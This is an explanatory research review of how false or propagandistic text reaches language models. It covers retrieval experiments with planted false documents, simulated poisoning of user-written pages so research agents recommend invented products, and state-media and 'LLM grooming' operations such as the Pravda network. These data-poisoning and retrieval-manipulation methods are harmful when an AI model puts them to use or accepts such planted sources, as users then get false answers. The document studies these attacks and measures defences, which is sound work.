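New findings are at particular risk of being wrongly flagged because they often contradict the best existing sources. In 2018, a filter that checked claims about Harrow Falls against official reports would have accepted the 18% figure and flagged the correction to 11%. A similar filter might also have flagged the 2019 study of neighbouring towns, which cast doubt on the accepted explanation for the fall in lead. There seems to be no study of how often falsehood filters would remove findings that later proved right. Researchers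 could test this by running a current filter on old papers whose claims were unpopular at the time but have since held up.

To remove the kind of vaccine story that had the largest effect on Facebook, a stricter filter would have to delete accurate reports of rare deaths, which doctors and regulators need. Labelling doubtful pages would do less damage than deleting them, because a mislabelled finding would stay in the corpus and later evidence could still support it. In the fine-tuning experiments that tagged definitions as reliable or unreliable, models relied less on the definitions tagged unreliable, but they still learned from them.

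## Experiments on how assistants weigh the sources they retrieve

A search can return a false page even if the developer kept it out of the training data. The page then enters the assistant's prompt, often alongside better ones, and the answer depends on how much weight the model gives each. Researchers study this weighting by giving models true and false documents whose contents they control.

### Reliable sources and popular ones

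Ashkinaze, Kurek and colleagues (2026), in *Information Discernment in Large Language Models*, ran about 670,000 trials of a test called Learn2Discern on 13 models, the newest of which was GPT-5. In each trial they asked a model a question with a numerical answer, such as the ratio of teachers to pupils in Angola in 1984. They then told it what figure a particular news site gave, and asked what it now thought the answer was. The site's figure was either correct or wrong by a factor of two or three. The 132 sites varied separately in popularity and in reliability, which was measured by Lin and colleagues' combined ratings.

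If $P_1$ is the model's first answer, $P_2$ its second, $T$ the true figure and $C$ the site's claim, then the size of the change and the improvement on offer are

$$\Delta = |P_1 - P_2|, \qquad I = |P_1 - T| - |C - T|.$$

Source discernment is the rank correlation between $\Delta$ and the site's reliability. It is 1 if the model always changes its answer more for a more reliable site, and 0 if reliability makes no difference. Truth discernment is the rank correlation between $\Delta$ and $I$. Suppose a model first guesses that lead in Harrow Falls fell by 20%, when the true figure is 11%. The health department's 18% would bring it closer to the truth ($I = 9 - 7 = 2$), while the pipe company's 40% would take it further away ($I = 9 - 29 = -20$). A model with good truth discernment would change its answer more for the health department's claim than for the pipe company's, which requires knowing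 enough to judge what is plausible.

Source discernment was between 0.02 and 0.06 for all 13 models. Overall, the changes correlated weakly with a site's popularity (0.07) and even more weakly with its reliability (0.03). Truth discernment varied more, from −0.25 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet to 0.22 for GPT-5. Newer and larger models did better on truth discernment but not on source discernment. Ashkinaze and colleagues suggest that better reasoning helps a model check a claim against its existing knowledge, whereas judging a source requires knowledge of that particular site.

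The models also used new information best on the kinds of question they already answered well. This is unfortunate, because people need search most where the models' own knowledge is poor.

These low scores don't necessarily mean the models behaved unreasonably. Ashkinaze and colleagues assigned figures to sites at random, so a respected newspaper's figure was as likely to be wrong as a fringe site's, and a model lost no accuracy by ignoring the site. A model might also doubt that a respected newspaper had printed a figure three times too high. The researchers partly addressed this doubt by telling two of the models that a web search had confirmed the quotation, and the results were similar.

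### Judging a source and acting on the judgement

A model may have low source discernment because it doesn't know which sites are reliable, or because it doesn't use what it knows. To separate these explanations, Ashkinaze and colleagues had the models rate each site's reliability before answering again. The models' ratings correlated at 0.41 with the real ratings, so the models knew moderately well which sites were reliable. The changes in their answers correlated at 0.46 with their own ratings, but at only 0.09 with the real ones. Both explanations therefore seem partly right.

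Ahdritz and Kleiman (2025) used more extreme sources in *The SMeL Test* and found a wider gap between how models judge sources and how they act on those judgements. They had GPT-4o write documents about invented government agencies, crimes and disasters in the style of sources ranging from *Encyclopaedia Britannica* to a fan fiction site, and labelled each document with a matching web address. All the models they tested could identify the better sources.

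In the first task, the only document with the answer came from an untrustworthy source. The prompt told the model to ignore such sources and to say "I don't know" if it had no other source. When the source was fan fiction, GPT-4o, o4-mini and o3 still gave the story's figure more than 96% of the time. Gemini 2.5 Pro gave it 71% of the time. When the source was the message board 4chan, Gemini 2.5 Pro gave the source's figure 37% of the time.

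The models did much better when they also had a reliable document with a slightly different figure. In 11 of the 12 pairings of a good source with a bad one, o3 gave the reliable figure in at least 92% of cases. So the models can prefer the better of two conflicting sources, but they tend to accept a bad source when no other source contradicts it.

That weakness matters for longer reports, in which much of the content comes from a single source. When o3 summarised one good and one bad document that gave different facts, 41% to 87% of the summaries included the bad document's invented fact, depending on the pairing. In one case, Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote in its reasoning that fan fiction is not a factual source, then named a grant programme that only the story mentioned. Similarly, a report on Harrow Falls might use the health department's account of the fall in lead but repeat the pipe company's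 claims about how long its pipes last.

Ahdritz and Kleiman also used real news articles, pairing Reuters stories with stories on the same events from unreliable sites. They inserted a small contradiction into each pair, such as one about the colour of someone's shirt. GPT-4o's error rate was 29%, compared with 20% on the artificial documents. The real articles resembled each other more in style than the artificial documents did, which suggests that the models partly relied on style to tell the sources apart. When Gemini 2.5 Pro failed, it mostly answered "I don't know", in one case while explaining that the Reuters article was more trustworthy.

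### Copies that look like confirmation

Several reports of the same event are better evidence than one, but only if the reporters gathered their information separately. *Copies Are Not Confirmations* (Metales, Grabenheinrich and Metales, 2026) measured how often news articles are copies and whether models treat copies as extra evidence.

In a sample of 200,000 English-language articles from 2017 to 2019, a program found a near-copy at another outlet for 18.9%. The true share is probably higher, because the sample was only about 28% of the collection and left out many of the matching articles. Of 150 detected pairs that the researchers labelled with an AI assistant's help, 123 were real cases of copying. These included 52 news agency stories, 40 stories shared by papers with the same owner, 22 syndicated pieces and 8 press releases. The other 27 pairs shared only standard text, such as login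 pages. Removing such text before the comparison left the overall share at 18.9%.

Metales and colleagues then gave four models 80 false claims about invented people and asked whether each claim was true. The models accepted almost none of the claims without a supporting report. The table shows the share they accepted after reading one or more reports, each from a different invented outlet.

| Model | One report | Three copies | Ten copies | Three copies with a note | Three different wordings |
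|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 6% | 71% | 44% | 74% | 34% |
| phi4 | 21% | 90% | 50% | 82% | 97% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 93% | 100% | 100% | 79% | 100% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 64% | 76% | 85% | 0% | 100% |

The two small models, Llama 3.2 and phi4, were far more likely to accept a false claim after seeing three copies of a report than after seeing one. The increase was not statistically significant for the two Gemini models, though Gemini 2.5 Flash already accepted 93% of the false claims after a single report, which left little room for an increase. Ten copies convinced the small models less often than three did, for reasons that are unclear. The number of outlets also mattered. When all three copies came from the same outlet, Llama 3.2 accepted none of the false claims and phi4 accepted 62%.

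The note said that all the reports were reprints of one wire story and therefore a single source. It made no significant difference to the small models. Gemini 2.5 Pro accepted 64% of the lies after one report without the note, but none after three copies with it. It also rejected true claims about invented people when the note accompanied them, so it seems to have treated the note as a warning rather than as information about the number of sources. A mistaken note could therefore make it reject true news.

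Because the people were invented, the models could rely only on the reports, and they accepted true and false claims about these people at nearly the same rates. Prior knowledge gave some protection. When false claims contradicted well-known facts, three copies raised phi4's acceptance rate only from 7% to 24%.

An obvious remedy is to find the copies and show the model only one report from each group. The program that Metales and colleagues used to find copies compares five-word sequences. It recognised 92% of reprints with light edits, but none of 600 articles that phi4, Llama 3.2 or Gemini 2.5 Flash had reworded. They therefore added a test that compares the names, dates, figures and quotations in two articles. If $E(x)$ is the set of such items in article $x$, the novelty of a later report $r$ compared with an earlier report $o$ is

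$$N(r \mid o) = \frac{|E(r) \setminus E(o)|}{|E(r)|}.$$

The test treats $r$ as a copy if $N$ is below 0.4. For example, a report with 4 new items out of 20 has a novelty of 0.2 and counts as a copy. The test caught 81% to 91% of the reworded articles, depending on which model reworded them, and wrongly flagged 1 of 100 independent reports. It caught 74% of rewrites that included invented details. It caught only 17% of the articles in which journalists had reworked a shared source, probably because journalists usually add names and figures of their own.

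If a detector recognises each copy of a report with a probability of 92%, and its misses are independent, it has a 57% chance ($1 - 0.92^{10}$) of missing at least one of ten copies and letting a second report through. In practice, the misses were concentrated on certain articles, so most groups of rewrites had none. In a test that inserted claims into real articles, showing phi4 only one report per group cut its acceptance of reworded lies from 67% to 14%, and its acceptance of true claims by 2.4 percentage points. This had no effect when two outlets had agreed on the same lie without copying each other.

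### A direct false answer against indirect evidence

The experiments described so far put the documents straight into the prompt, while *DRNoise* (2026) tests agents that do their own searching. Each of its 100 tasks has two versions. In the clean version, the agent searches a collection with two sets of records. It can work out the answer from either set, although no single record states it. The noisy version adds one ordinary-looking document that directly states a wrong answer.

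One task asks which supplier had a valid safety certificate on 31 March 2024 and delivered all three of its March shipments on time. To answer, the agent has to match supplier codes to names, check certificate expiry dates and compare scheduled with actual arrival times. The records show that the answer is Brindle Components, but in the noisy version, a trade publication's review says that Orison Fabrication met both conditions.

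The table gives averages over three runs. The last column shows how often the model gave the planted answer in the noisy version of a task, counting only tasks it had solved in the clean version.

| Model | Correct, clean | Correct, noisy | Gave the planted answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 96.3% | 26.0% | 72.6% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 88.7% | 1.0% | 98.1% |
| MiMo v2.5 | 82.0% | 1.0% | 96.3% |
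| GPT-5.4 | 81.7% | 15.7% | 80.4% |
| Qwen3-32B | 13.0% | 5.7% | 61.3% |

Accuracy fell by 66 to 88 percentage points for the four models that did well on the clean tasks. Qwen3-32B lost less only because it had solved so few of them. The drop also occurred in a different research agent, MiroFlow, where GPT-5.4 fell from 70% to 22%.

GPT-5.4 retrieved at least one true record in every noisy task, so it had some good evidence even when it failed. But it searched less, 4.5 times on average instead of 7.1, and found a complete set of records in only 16 tasks instead of 45. When the researchers put all the records and the false document directly into its prompt, it solved 91 of the 100 tasks. It could usually work out the right answer from a full set of evidence, but it often did not collect that evidence when a document offered a ready-made answer.

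### Stopping too early

*DRNoise* includes a simple mathematical model of this behaviour. Suppose that an agent has read the false answer and needs $m$ more pieces of evidence to refute it. Before each further search, it stops with probability $s$ and gives the false answer. If it continues, it finds the next piece, and once it has all $m$ pieces it always answers correctly. The chance that it never stops early is $(1-s)^m$, so the chance of a false answer is

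$$1 - (1-s)^m.$$

With $s = 0.2$ and $m = 3$, this is $1 - 0.8^3 = 0.488$. The agent is wrong almost half the time, even though it has only a one in five chance of stopping at each step and never makes a mistake once it has the evidence. Allowing it more searches would not help, because it ends the search itself.

The risk is higher if some searches find nothing useful. If each search finds the next piece with probability $p$, and there is no limit on the number of searches, the chance that the agent gets all the evidence before it stops is

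$$\left(\frac{(1-s)\,p}{s + (1-s)\,p}\right)^m.$$

With $p = 0.5$ and the same $s$ and $m$, this is $(0.4/0.6)^3$, or about 0.30, so the agent gives the false answer about 70% of the time.

These formulas show that an agent can be perfect on clean tasks and still fail often on noisy ones. The researchers did not measure $s$, $p$ or $m$, so the formulas do not estimate how any real agent performs. Early stopping does not explain every failure. The researchers closely examined three runs in which GPT-5.4 gave the planted answer, and in two of them it had already retrieved a record that contradicted that answer. In one of these two, it made nine searches, found that a supplier's shipment due at 11:30 had arrived at 12:06, and still named that supplier as having delivered everything on time.

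The tasks are hard partly because the truth is indirect and the falsehood is not. When the researchers replaced one set of records with a document that stated the right answer, GPT-5.4 solved 63 noisy tasks instead of 12. (The 12 comes from a single run that the researchers used for all such comparisons, so it is lower than the average in the table.)

### What makes a false document persuasive

Zhu and colleagues studied full research reports instead of short answers. For each of 100 research questions, they chose a false conclusion and had a model write documents to support it. One was that a chemistry program had a new feature and that 92% of research groups in the field already used it. The feature does not exist. They gave the documents to two open research agents, DeerFlow and WebThinker, each running on three models, and separately to Gemini Deep Research. A report counted as a failure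 only if it endorsed the false conclusion, not if it merely mentioned it.

Without the documents, none of the open agents' reports endorsed the false conclusions. With one document, an average of 54.7% did. Adding more documents made little difference, with averages of 61.0% for three and 58.3% for five. The number mattered more for Gemini Deep Research, which endorsed 27% of the false conclusions after one document and 54% after three.

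Before the experiment, five models with web search checked the documents, and Zhu and colleagues kept only those that all five classified as misleading. Three of the five were the models that ran the open agents. This shows that a model can reject a document when checking it is the whole task, and then rely on it when it is one of many sources in a longer piece of research. Because the documents were selected this way, the check does not measure how often models recognise false documents in general.

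Agents accept false claims somewhat less often when the source has low authority, but only slightly more often when it is very prestigious than when it is ordinary. The open agents endorsed 61.0% of false conclusions from institutions that sounded highly authoritative, 57.7% from those of medium authority and 46.2% from those of low authority. Gemini Deep Research's rates varied more, at 54%, 46% and 8%. In *DRNoise*, GPT-5.4 was tested on tasks it had solved without planted falsehoods. It gave the planted answer in 84% of them when the source was a trade publication, 83% when it was an official audit report and 54% when it was an anonymous forum post with more hesitant wording.

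The document's form affected the open agents more than the institution's authority did. They endorsed 61.0% of false conclusions from documents written like research papers, 53.0% from blogs, 44.0% from news articles and 37.5% from social media posts. But the papers also contained more detail than the posts, which may explain some of this effect.

The documents misled the agents most when they arrived at the end of the research. The open agents endorsed 40.5% of the false conclusions when the documents appeared in the first search results, 44.2% when they appeared in later searches, and 85.5% when Zhu and colleagues added them after the last real search results, just before the agent wrote its report. An agent that receives a document earlier can still find contrary evidence or drop the document as it does more research. The design may also have contributed to the difference, because the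 documents added at the end always reached the agent, while those meant for later searches did so only if they matched one. The documents' position in a list of results hardly mattered.

### Instructions and second checks

Telling an agent in general terms to verify its answer helps a little. In *DRNoise*, telling GPT-5.4 to check its answer against the evidence and keep searching raised its score on noisy tasks from 12 to 28 out of 100. Two instructions that specifically warned against summaries stating a direct answer raised it to 67 and 64, but they describe the exact trap in the test, so they would probably help less against other kinds of false document.

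Zhu and colleagues tried two defences on DeerFlow, which had endorsed 60% to 76% of the false conclusions, depending on the model. They first instructed it to treat retrieved information as unverified until a primary source or several independent sources supported it, which cut the rate to between 37% and 57%. They then tested the second defence alone, having another agent check the finished report claim by claim, and the rate was between 20% and 58%.

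With both defences, the rate was between 15% and 62%. The combination worked best for two of the models, but for the third, Intern-S1-Pro, it did worse than either defence alone. The checking agent searched the same collection as the first agent, so it could find the false document again and take it as support.

Asking a model to give more weight to reliable sources can also backfire. One of the instructions that Ashkinaze and colleagues tested was to update answers in proportion to the source's reliability. Models given this instruction distinguished better between reliable and unreliable sources, but they changed their answers too readily and abandoned correct answers more often.

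### Pages that anyone can edit

All these tests assume that a false document gets into the search results. One of the easiest ways for that to happen is through user-written sites. Zhang and colleagues found that three open agents took about a fifth of their pages from such sites. For two commercial agents, they could see only the sources cited in the final report. User-written pages made up 12.1% of the citations in Gemini Deep Research's reports and 0.4% (3 of 748) in those of OpenAI's deep research agent, though OpenAI's agent may have read more such pages without citing them.

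Zhang and colleagues chose topics on which people often ask each other for advice, such as cancelling a subscription or picking a restaurant, so the shares are probably lower for academic questions. The shares also varied by topic within the study. On weight-loss supplements, hardly any user-written pages came up for more than one question.

For other topics, the same few pages kept coming up. OmniThink retrieved the same YouTube page for all 11 questions in a group about comparing products. A single altered page could therefore affect the answers to many questions. Zhang and colleagues simulated such an alteration by changing the search results that the open agents received, without changing the live web, so that one user-written page recommended an invented product or business. When an agent retrieved the altered page, 38% to 51% of its reports mentioned the invented name. Across all questions,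 including those for which the page never came up, 22% to 37% of reports did. In a separate test with 460 questions about supplements and similar substances, one agent recommended a nonexistent compound in 10% of its reports.

These agents ran on GPT-4o-mini, an old and small model, and newer ones may be harder to mislead. But after an early version of the study came out, moderators of online communities about supplements reported that people were already planting such content. The moderators changed their rules in response.

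The simplest defence is to block user-written sites. Zhang and colleagues tried this with one agent, Co-STORM, and the average quality score of its reports fell only from 4.30 to 4.26 out of 5. They still conclude that blocking makes reports worse, because it removes first-hand experience along with the planted text. That seems plausible for a question about cancelling a subscription, but their measurements do not show it. The score came from another language model, which may not detect what is missing.

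### What artificial documents can show about the open web

A controlled collection lets researchers know for certain which answer is right and what caused an error. In *DRNoise*, the clean and noisy versions of a task differ by one document, so the drop in accuracy must come from that document. Invented people and companies also prevent a model from answering from memory. Neither is possible with a live search engine, whose results change from day to day.

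However, the error rates do not carry over to ordinary use, because the researchers made false documents available for every question. The share of reports that adopt a false conclusion is the chance that the agent retrieves a false document multiplied by the chance that it then adopts the document's conclusion. When WebThinker ran on Intern-S1-Pro, it retrieved the planted documents in 72% of tasks and adopted the conclusion in 76.4% of those, so 55% of its reports adopted a false conclusion. If an agent retrieved such a document in only 1% of its tasks and adopted the conclusion at the same rate, about 0.8% of its reports would adopt a false conclusion. How often agents encounter convincing false documents on the real web is unknown, and it surely differs greatly between subjects.

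Agents may also behave differently on the open web. An invented trade publication has no reputation, and an invented company has no earlier news coverage that could contradict a false claim about it. A false claim about a famous event would compete with many pages that state the truth directly, and GPT-5.4's jump from 12 to 63 correct answers suggests that even one such page helps a lot. Obscure questions are closer to the experiments. In Harrow Falls, the pipe company states its 40% figure directly, but a good answer has to combine the 2018 correction with a study of other towns.

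In other respects, the tests may be too easy, because most of the documents were fixed in advance, whereas real authors can adapt theirs. Audits with real propaganda capture more of this adaptation, but researchers cannot control what else the assistant finds.

Most of these tests also measure only one kind of mistake. The main version of *DRNoise* never adds a correct direct statement, so an agent that distrusted every direct statement would do well on it. The same approach would work poorly for Harrow Falls, where the correct figure comes from a direct statement, the health department's 2018 correction.

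## State media and propaganda in real training data

In the experiments with planted documents, the researchers knew exactly what they had added to the training data. Outsiders don't know exactly what a commercial model was trained on, so they have to infer how real propaganda affects it. The most thorough attempt to do this is *State media control influences large language models*, by Waight, Yang and colleagues, published in *Nature* in May 2026. It contains six studies, five about China and one about 37 other countries.

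| Study | What the researchers did | Kind of evidence |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Searched an open corpus for text from Chinese state media | Descriptive |
| 2 | Had commercial models complete phrases typical of that text | Indirect sign of what the models trained on |
| 3 | Trained an open model further on such text | Experiment on training text |
| 4 | Asked commercial models about China in Chinese and in English | Experiment on the language of the question |
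| 5 | Did the same with real people's questions | Experiment on the language of the question |
| 6 | Compared answers about 37 countries with press freedom there | Correlation |

### Chinese state media in an open corpus

The first study searched the 189 million Chinese documents in CulturaX, an open corpus derived from Common Crawl. The researchers compared them with about 530,000 newspaper articles they had traced to scripts from the central government, and about 199,000 articles from Xuexi Qiangguo, an app that teaches users "Xi Jinping Thought". They call both collections state-coordinated media.

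To find copied text, they compared five-word sequences. If $A$ and $B$ are the sets of such sequences in two documents, and no sequence repeats within a document, the similarity is

$$\frac{|A \cap B|}{\sqrt{|A|\,|B|}}.$$

A web page and an article counted as a match if their similarity was at least 0.2. For example, a page with 400 sequences and an article with 100 that share 40 sequences have a similarity of 40/200, or 0.2. Two research assistants checked a sample of pairs just above this minimum. One found copying in 85.6% of them and the other in 94.8%.

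About 3.1 million documents matched, or 1.64% of the Chinese part of the corpus. The share was higher among documents that mentioned particular leaders or political institutions, at between 3.3% and 24% depending on the keyword. The rates for football and the weather were close to the average.

Most matching pages shared only some passages with a state article, often in the standard wording Chinese officials and newspapers use. Only 12% of the matching pages came from a known government or news site, so a filter that blocked such sites would miss most of this text.

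The matching documents outnumber those with text from Chinese-language Wikipedia by about 12 to 1 when copies on any website are counted for both. The ratio is 41 to 1 if Wikipedia text is counted only on Wikipedia itself, but that comparison is less fair.

### Phrases that commercial models can complete

Commercial developers might have filtered state-coordinated media out of their training data. To check, Waight and colleagues picked 1,000 twenty-word phrases especially typical of such media and gave the first ten words of each to three GPT and two Claude models. They counted a phrase as memorised if the model's ending differed from the real one by less than 40% of its characters.

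The models completed between 3% and almost 10% of the phrases, a rate at least as high as for phrases typical of other Chinese web pages. These rates are not low for such a test, because models can reproduce only a small part of their training data. An earlier study estimated that part at about 1% for GPT-J, an older model with 6 billion parameters.

The researchers estimated that the state phrases were less predictable than the comparison phrases, so the models probably did not complete them just because political slogans are easy to guess. The models also reproduced some three-sentence passages picked at random from widely reprinted state articles. They had therefore probably trained on this wording, though perhaps from copies on other sites.

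### Training a model on state media

Only the third study changed what a model trained on. Waight and colleagues further pretrained Llama 2 13B, which had seen very little Chinese, on up to 64,000 Chinese documents. Separate runs used scripted news, other state-controlled news on similar topics from the same years, or ordinary web pages from CulturaX. They then gave each model the same instruction tuning in English.

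GPT-4o compared the models' answers to 144 questions about China with those of a model that had received only the instruction tuning. After training on 6,400 scripted articles, the new model gave the answer more favourable to the Chinese government almost 80% of the time. When the researchers asked in Chinese whether China was an autocracy, the original model answered that it was. The model trained on 64,000 scripted articles answered that China was a democratic country, while the model trained on ordinary web pages still called it autocratic.

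All three kinds of text made answers more favourable, so some of the effect may come from Chinese text in general. But scripted news had the largest effect, even compared with other state-controlled news about similar events. The effect was strongest when the questions were in Chinese. It was also larger in Japanese, which shares many characters with Chinese, than in languages with a different script.

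In the paper's published reviews, one referee objected that a commercial corpus mixes propaganda with neutral and critical text, whereas the small model in this experiment trained on almost nothing but propaganda at the end. The researchers agreed that the experiment was only suggestive, but replied that state text makes up a large share of Chinese documents about politics. They also acknowledge that text from late in training tends to influence a model more. The experiment therefore shows that such text can change a model's answers, but not how much it has changed ChatGPT's or Claude's answers.

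### The same question in two languages

If commercial models learned from Chinese state media, their answers about China should be more favourable in Chinese than in English. Waight and colleagues tested this with GPT-3.5 in November 2023. They translated the answers so that nine research assistants could compare each pair without knowing which answer came from the Chinese question.

For questions about China, the assistants found the answer to the Chinese version more favourable in 75.3% of comparisons. For questions on other subjects, the figure was 52.8%, close to chance. In a larger test with other models as judges, the figure for China ranged from 68.8% for Claude 3 Sonnet to 88.2% for Claude 3 Opus.

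The same pattern appeared with 822 real questions from WildChat, a public collection of ChatGPT conversations. After a referee objected that WildChat's users were volunteers and might not be typical, the researchers added 130 questions from two Chinese question-and-answer sites and got similar results.

Because the researchers chose the language of each question, these experiments show that the language changes the answer, but they do not show why. Asking in Chinese did not consistently favour the governments of English-speaking countries, which suggests that the cause is not simply that writing in Chinese is more positive about governments in general. Several models did, however, become more favourable to Russia and North Korea. It is harder to rule out that people who write in Chinese think better of China for reasons unrelated to state media.

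The companies' post-training might also make a model more critical of governments in English than in other languages. Fortune (2026) reports that Meta's Oversight Board found models from four US companies were more than twice as likely to refuse to criticise governments that restrict political speech. Models usually learn to refuse requests in post-training, so it could add to a slant that began in pretraining.

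### Thirty-seven countries

In the sixth study, Waight and colleagues looked for the same pattern elsewhere, in 37 countries that are each home to at least 70% of the speakers of their national language. They asked four GPT and Claude models 4,941 questions about these countries' governments and leaders, in both the national language and English, and compared the results with the World Press Freedom Index.

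The less free a country's press, the more favourably models described its government when asked in the country's own language rather than in English. In countries with the freest press, the language made little difference or the English answers were slightly more favourable. Questions about the United States and China in the same languages did not produce this pattern, so a generally polite style in some languages does not explain it.

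Weak post-training in small languages is not a full explanation either, because Icelandic and Estonian are also small and are spoken in countries with a free press. Still, this is a correlation, and countries without a free press differ from others in many ways. For example, fear of punishment may keep ordinary people from criticising the government online even where no editor controls what they write.

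Waight and colleagues acknowledge that each study has other possible explanations, but argue that state control of the media best explains all six together. Their argument is persuasive about the direction of the effect. Post-training alone would not explain why models complete state-media phrases, and the habits of Chinese speakers would not explain the pattern across 37 countries. But no study measures how much of the difference in any commercial model comes from state media. Measuring that would require retraining the model without state media.

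The same referee also questioned the paper's originality, because earlier work had found political differences between languages and because models generally reflect their training data. The researchers replied that training on many languages together, followed by post-training, might have evened out these differences. In their view, the new contribution was to link the differences to state media and show how large its influence is.

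### The replication with newer models

By the time the paper appeared, the companies had largely retired the models in it, so the team used newer models to repeat the phrase test, the comparison of Chinese and English, and the comparison between countries. They did not repeat the training experiment.

According to Messing, one of the researchers, the correlation between press freedom and favourable answers was −0.89 across 38 countries, where −1 would be a perfect inverse relation. Every newer model still gave more favourable answers about China's leaders and institutions in Chinese than in English. The newer models also completed far more of the state-media phrases. Larger models generally memorise more of their training data, so this does not necessarily mean that the newer models trained on more state media.

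DeepSeek V4 Pro, from a Chinese company, was the one of nine models that gave the most favourable answers about China, in both languages. Chinese developers must follow Chinese rules about what their models may say, which is a more direct form of control. The slant in American models is different because the Chinese government does not regulate their developers.

### Influence that nobody aimed at models

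Waight and colleagues use the term "institutional influence" for the way a powerful institution shapes the text that models later learn from. A government that scripts newspaper articles for its own citizens can affect a model without intending to. In Good Authority's *State media control impacts the output of U.S.-based LLMs*, the researchers write that they have no evidence that governments have tried to influence models this way, but they expect future attempts.

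Some researchers expect institutional influence to be strongest when an institution publishes a lot of consistently worded text in a language that has little other text online and few speakers abroad. State media also tend to be free to read, while many independent newspapers charge readers or try to keep AI companies from using their articles.

Institutional influence can also improve answers. In a smaller study of vaccination schedules, Waight and colleagues looked at countries whose official schedule differs from that of the United States. The more exclusively a language was spoken in one of these countries, the more often models answered questions in that language with the country's official schedule. This helps parents who ask when their child should have a vaccine.

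The clearest evidence that some organisations deliberately write for models comes from 73 leaked documents of the Social Design Agency, a Russian company under Western sanctions. A Ukrainian summary of Bloomberg's investigation, InternetUA's *Росія масово створює сайти із пропагандою та фейками, щоб маніпулювати ШІ* (2026), describes plans for websites that resemble Wikipedia, news outlets and think tanks, meant to influence search engines and chatbots. One plan for Germany called for about 200,000 pages. The company set up at least three of the Wikipedia-like sites, but the hosting provider later blocked them. The documents don't show whether the company changed any model's answers.

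### The Pravda network

The best-known operation that researchers suspect of targeting models is the Pravda network, a group of pro-Kremlin websites. CheckFirst's *Introducing our new Pravda network dataset* (2026) explains that the sites republish posts in bulk from Russian state media, pro-Kremlin Telegram channels and official websites, and produce nothing original. In February 2024 the French agency VIGINUM exposed the network and linked it to TigerWeb, an IT company in occupied Crimea. The European Union sanctioned TigerWeb in July 2025.

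By 28 October 2026, CheckFirst had collected 15,046,455 of the network's articles from 88 websites in 47 languages, going back to June 2023. The total had been about 7 million before CheckFirst rebuilt its collection, but part of the increase is old articles it had missed. The network published 6.8 million articles in 2025 and 5.2 million in the first ten months of 2026, so its daily output fell slightly, from nearly 19,000 articles to about 17,000.

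The claim that these sites are meant for models became widely known in March 2025. Meduza's *Russian disinformation network flooded training data to manipulate Western AI chatbots* (2025) reported that NewsGuard, a company that rates news sites, believed the network was trying to change chatbots' answers rather than reach human readers. Publishing in bulk so that language models will learn or retrieve the content is called LLM grooming. Other researchers think chatbots cite these sites mainly because little credible information exists on some subjects. Both views concern what chatbots retrieve, and neither is evidence that a model learned anything from the network in training.

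### The audit of Common Crawl

The Digital Forensic Research Lab at the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, searched for the network's articles in Common Crawl, a web archive that many developers train on. *Pravda in the pipeline*, the lab's April 2026 report, found that the archive held only 37 of the network's English-language articles in November 2024 and about 40,000 a year later. The English site has a sitemap, a list of its pages that helps crawlers find them, but ordinary sites also provide sitemaps for search engines.

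Common Crawl releases about 2 billion pages each month, so 40,000 pages would be 0.002% of one release. DFRLab still expects them to affect answers on subjects that matter to Russian foreign policy, where other text may be scarce. This is plausible, since Chinese state text was far more common in documents about politics than in the corpus as a whole. But DFRLab did not measure the network's share of the text on any subject.

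DFRLab looked for signs that a model had learned propaganda by giving Llama 3.1 405B Base the opening sentence of an article and checking whether it produced the rest. A base model has had no post-training, which makes the test easier. But this model's training data ends in December 2023, before the Pravda network published most of its articles, so DFRLab could not properly test whether models had learned from the network. It tested text from other operations instead.

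| Text | In Common Crawl | Did Llama reproduce it? |
|---|---|---|
| Article by the Russian broadcaster RT on supposed US biolabs in Ukraine | At least 17 copies in 2023 | Yes, almost word for word |
| A site run by Doppelgänger, a Russian influence campaign | Nearly 10,000 pages | No |
| Articles from Glassbridge, a network of Chinese PR firms | Pages without the article text | No |
| Press release about a documentary by the Chinese broadcaster CGTN | Yes | Yes, almost word for word |

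The Glassbridge propaganda articles were missing from Common Crawl's archive because the sites load their text with JavaScript, which the archive's crawler does not run.

DFRLab concludes that propaganda has already compromised training data. The RT and CGTN results suggest that Llama was trained on some state media text, though that text may have come from copies on other sites. These results are not evidence that any model learned from the Pravda network.

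A page in Common Crawl does not necessarily influence a model's answers, because the developer's filters may remove it or post-training may weaken what the model learned from it. Even a model that can recite the RT article may reject the article's claim when a user asks about biolabs. Conversely, Llama may have trained on the Doppelgänger pages even if it cannot recite them, because models reproduce very little of their training data.

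A better test would be to train two models that differ only in whether their data includes the network's pages, then ask both about the subjects the network covers. No experiment of this kind seems to have been published.

DFRLab recommends that developers check public archives and remove known propaganda before training. This is fairly easy for the Pravda network's own pages, because researchers keep lists of its sites, but removing those pages would not remove the original posts that the network copies.

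## Audits that ask deployed assistants about known falsehoods

Auditors test commercial assistants by asking them questions, because outsiders can't inspect the training data or search index. They start with claims that fact-checkers have already shown to be false, turn each into one or more questions, put these to several assistants and sort the answers by how they treat the claim. This tests the training, web search and safety rules together, so auditors can't tell from a false answer which part went wrong.

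### Choosing the claims and the questions

A neutral question asks whether a claim is true, for example "Did lead levels in Harrow Falls drop by 40%?" A leading question assumes the claim is true, as in "Why did lead levels in Harrow Falls drop by 40%?" Some auditors also use malign prompts, which ask for false content outright, such as an article celebrating the 40% drop.

NewsGuard's *A well-funded Moscow-based global 'news' network has infected Western artificial intelligence tools* (2025) tested ten chatbots, including ChatGPT-4o, Claude, Gemini and Copilot, with all three kinds of prompt. The audit covered 15 false claims that the Pravda network had spread, such as the claim that Ukraine's president had banned Donald Trump's app Truth Social. Of the 450 answers, 33.55% repeated the false claim, 48.22% debunked it and 18.22% did neither.

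Such a figure is an average over kinds of prompt. If a share $w_k$ of the prompts is of kind $k$, and a share $f_k$ of the answers to them repeats the claim, the overall rate is

$$F = \sum_k w_k f_k.$$

Suppose that chatbots repeated a false claim in 10% of answers to neutral questions, 25% of those to leading questions and 65% of those to malign prompts. If an audit used equal numbers of each, the overall rate would be 33%, or 17.5% without the malign prompts. Someone who asks for propaganda wants the false answer, so malign prompts measure how easily people can misuse a chatbot. Neutral and leading questions are better measures of the risk to an honest reader.

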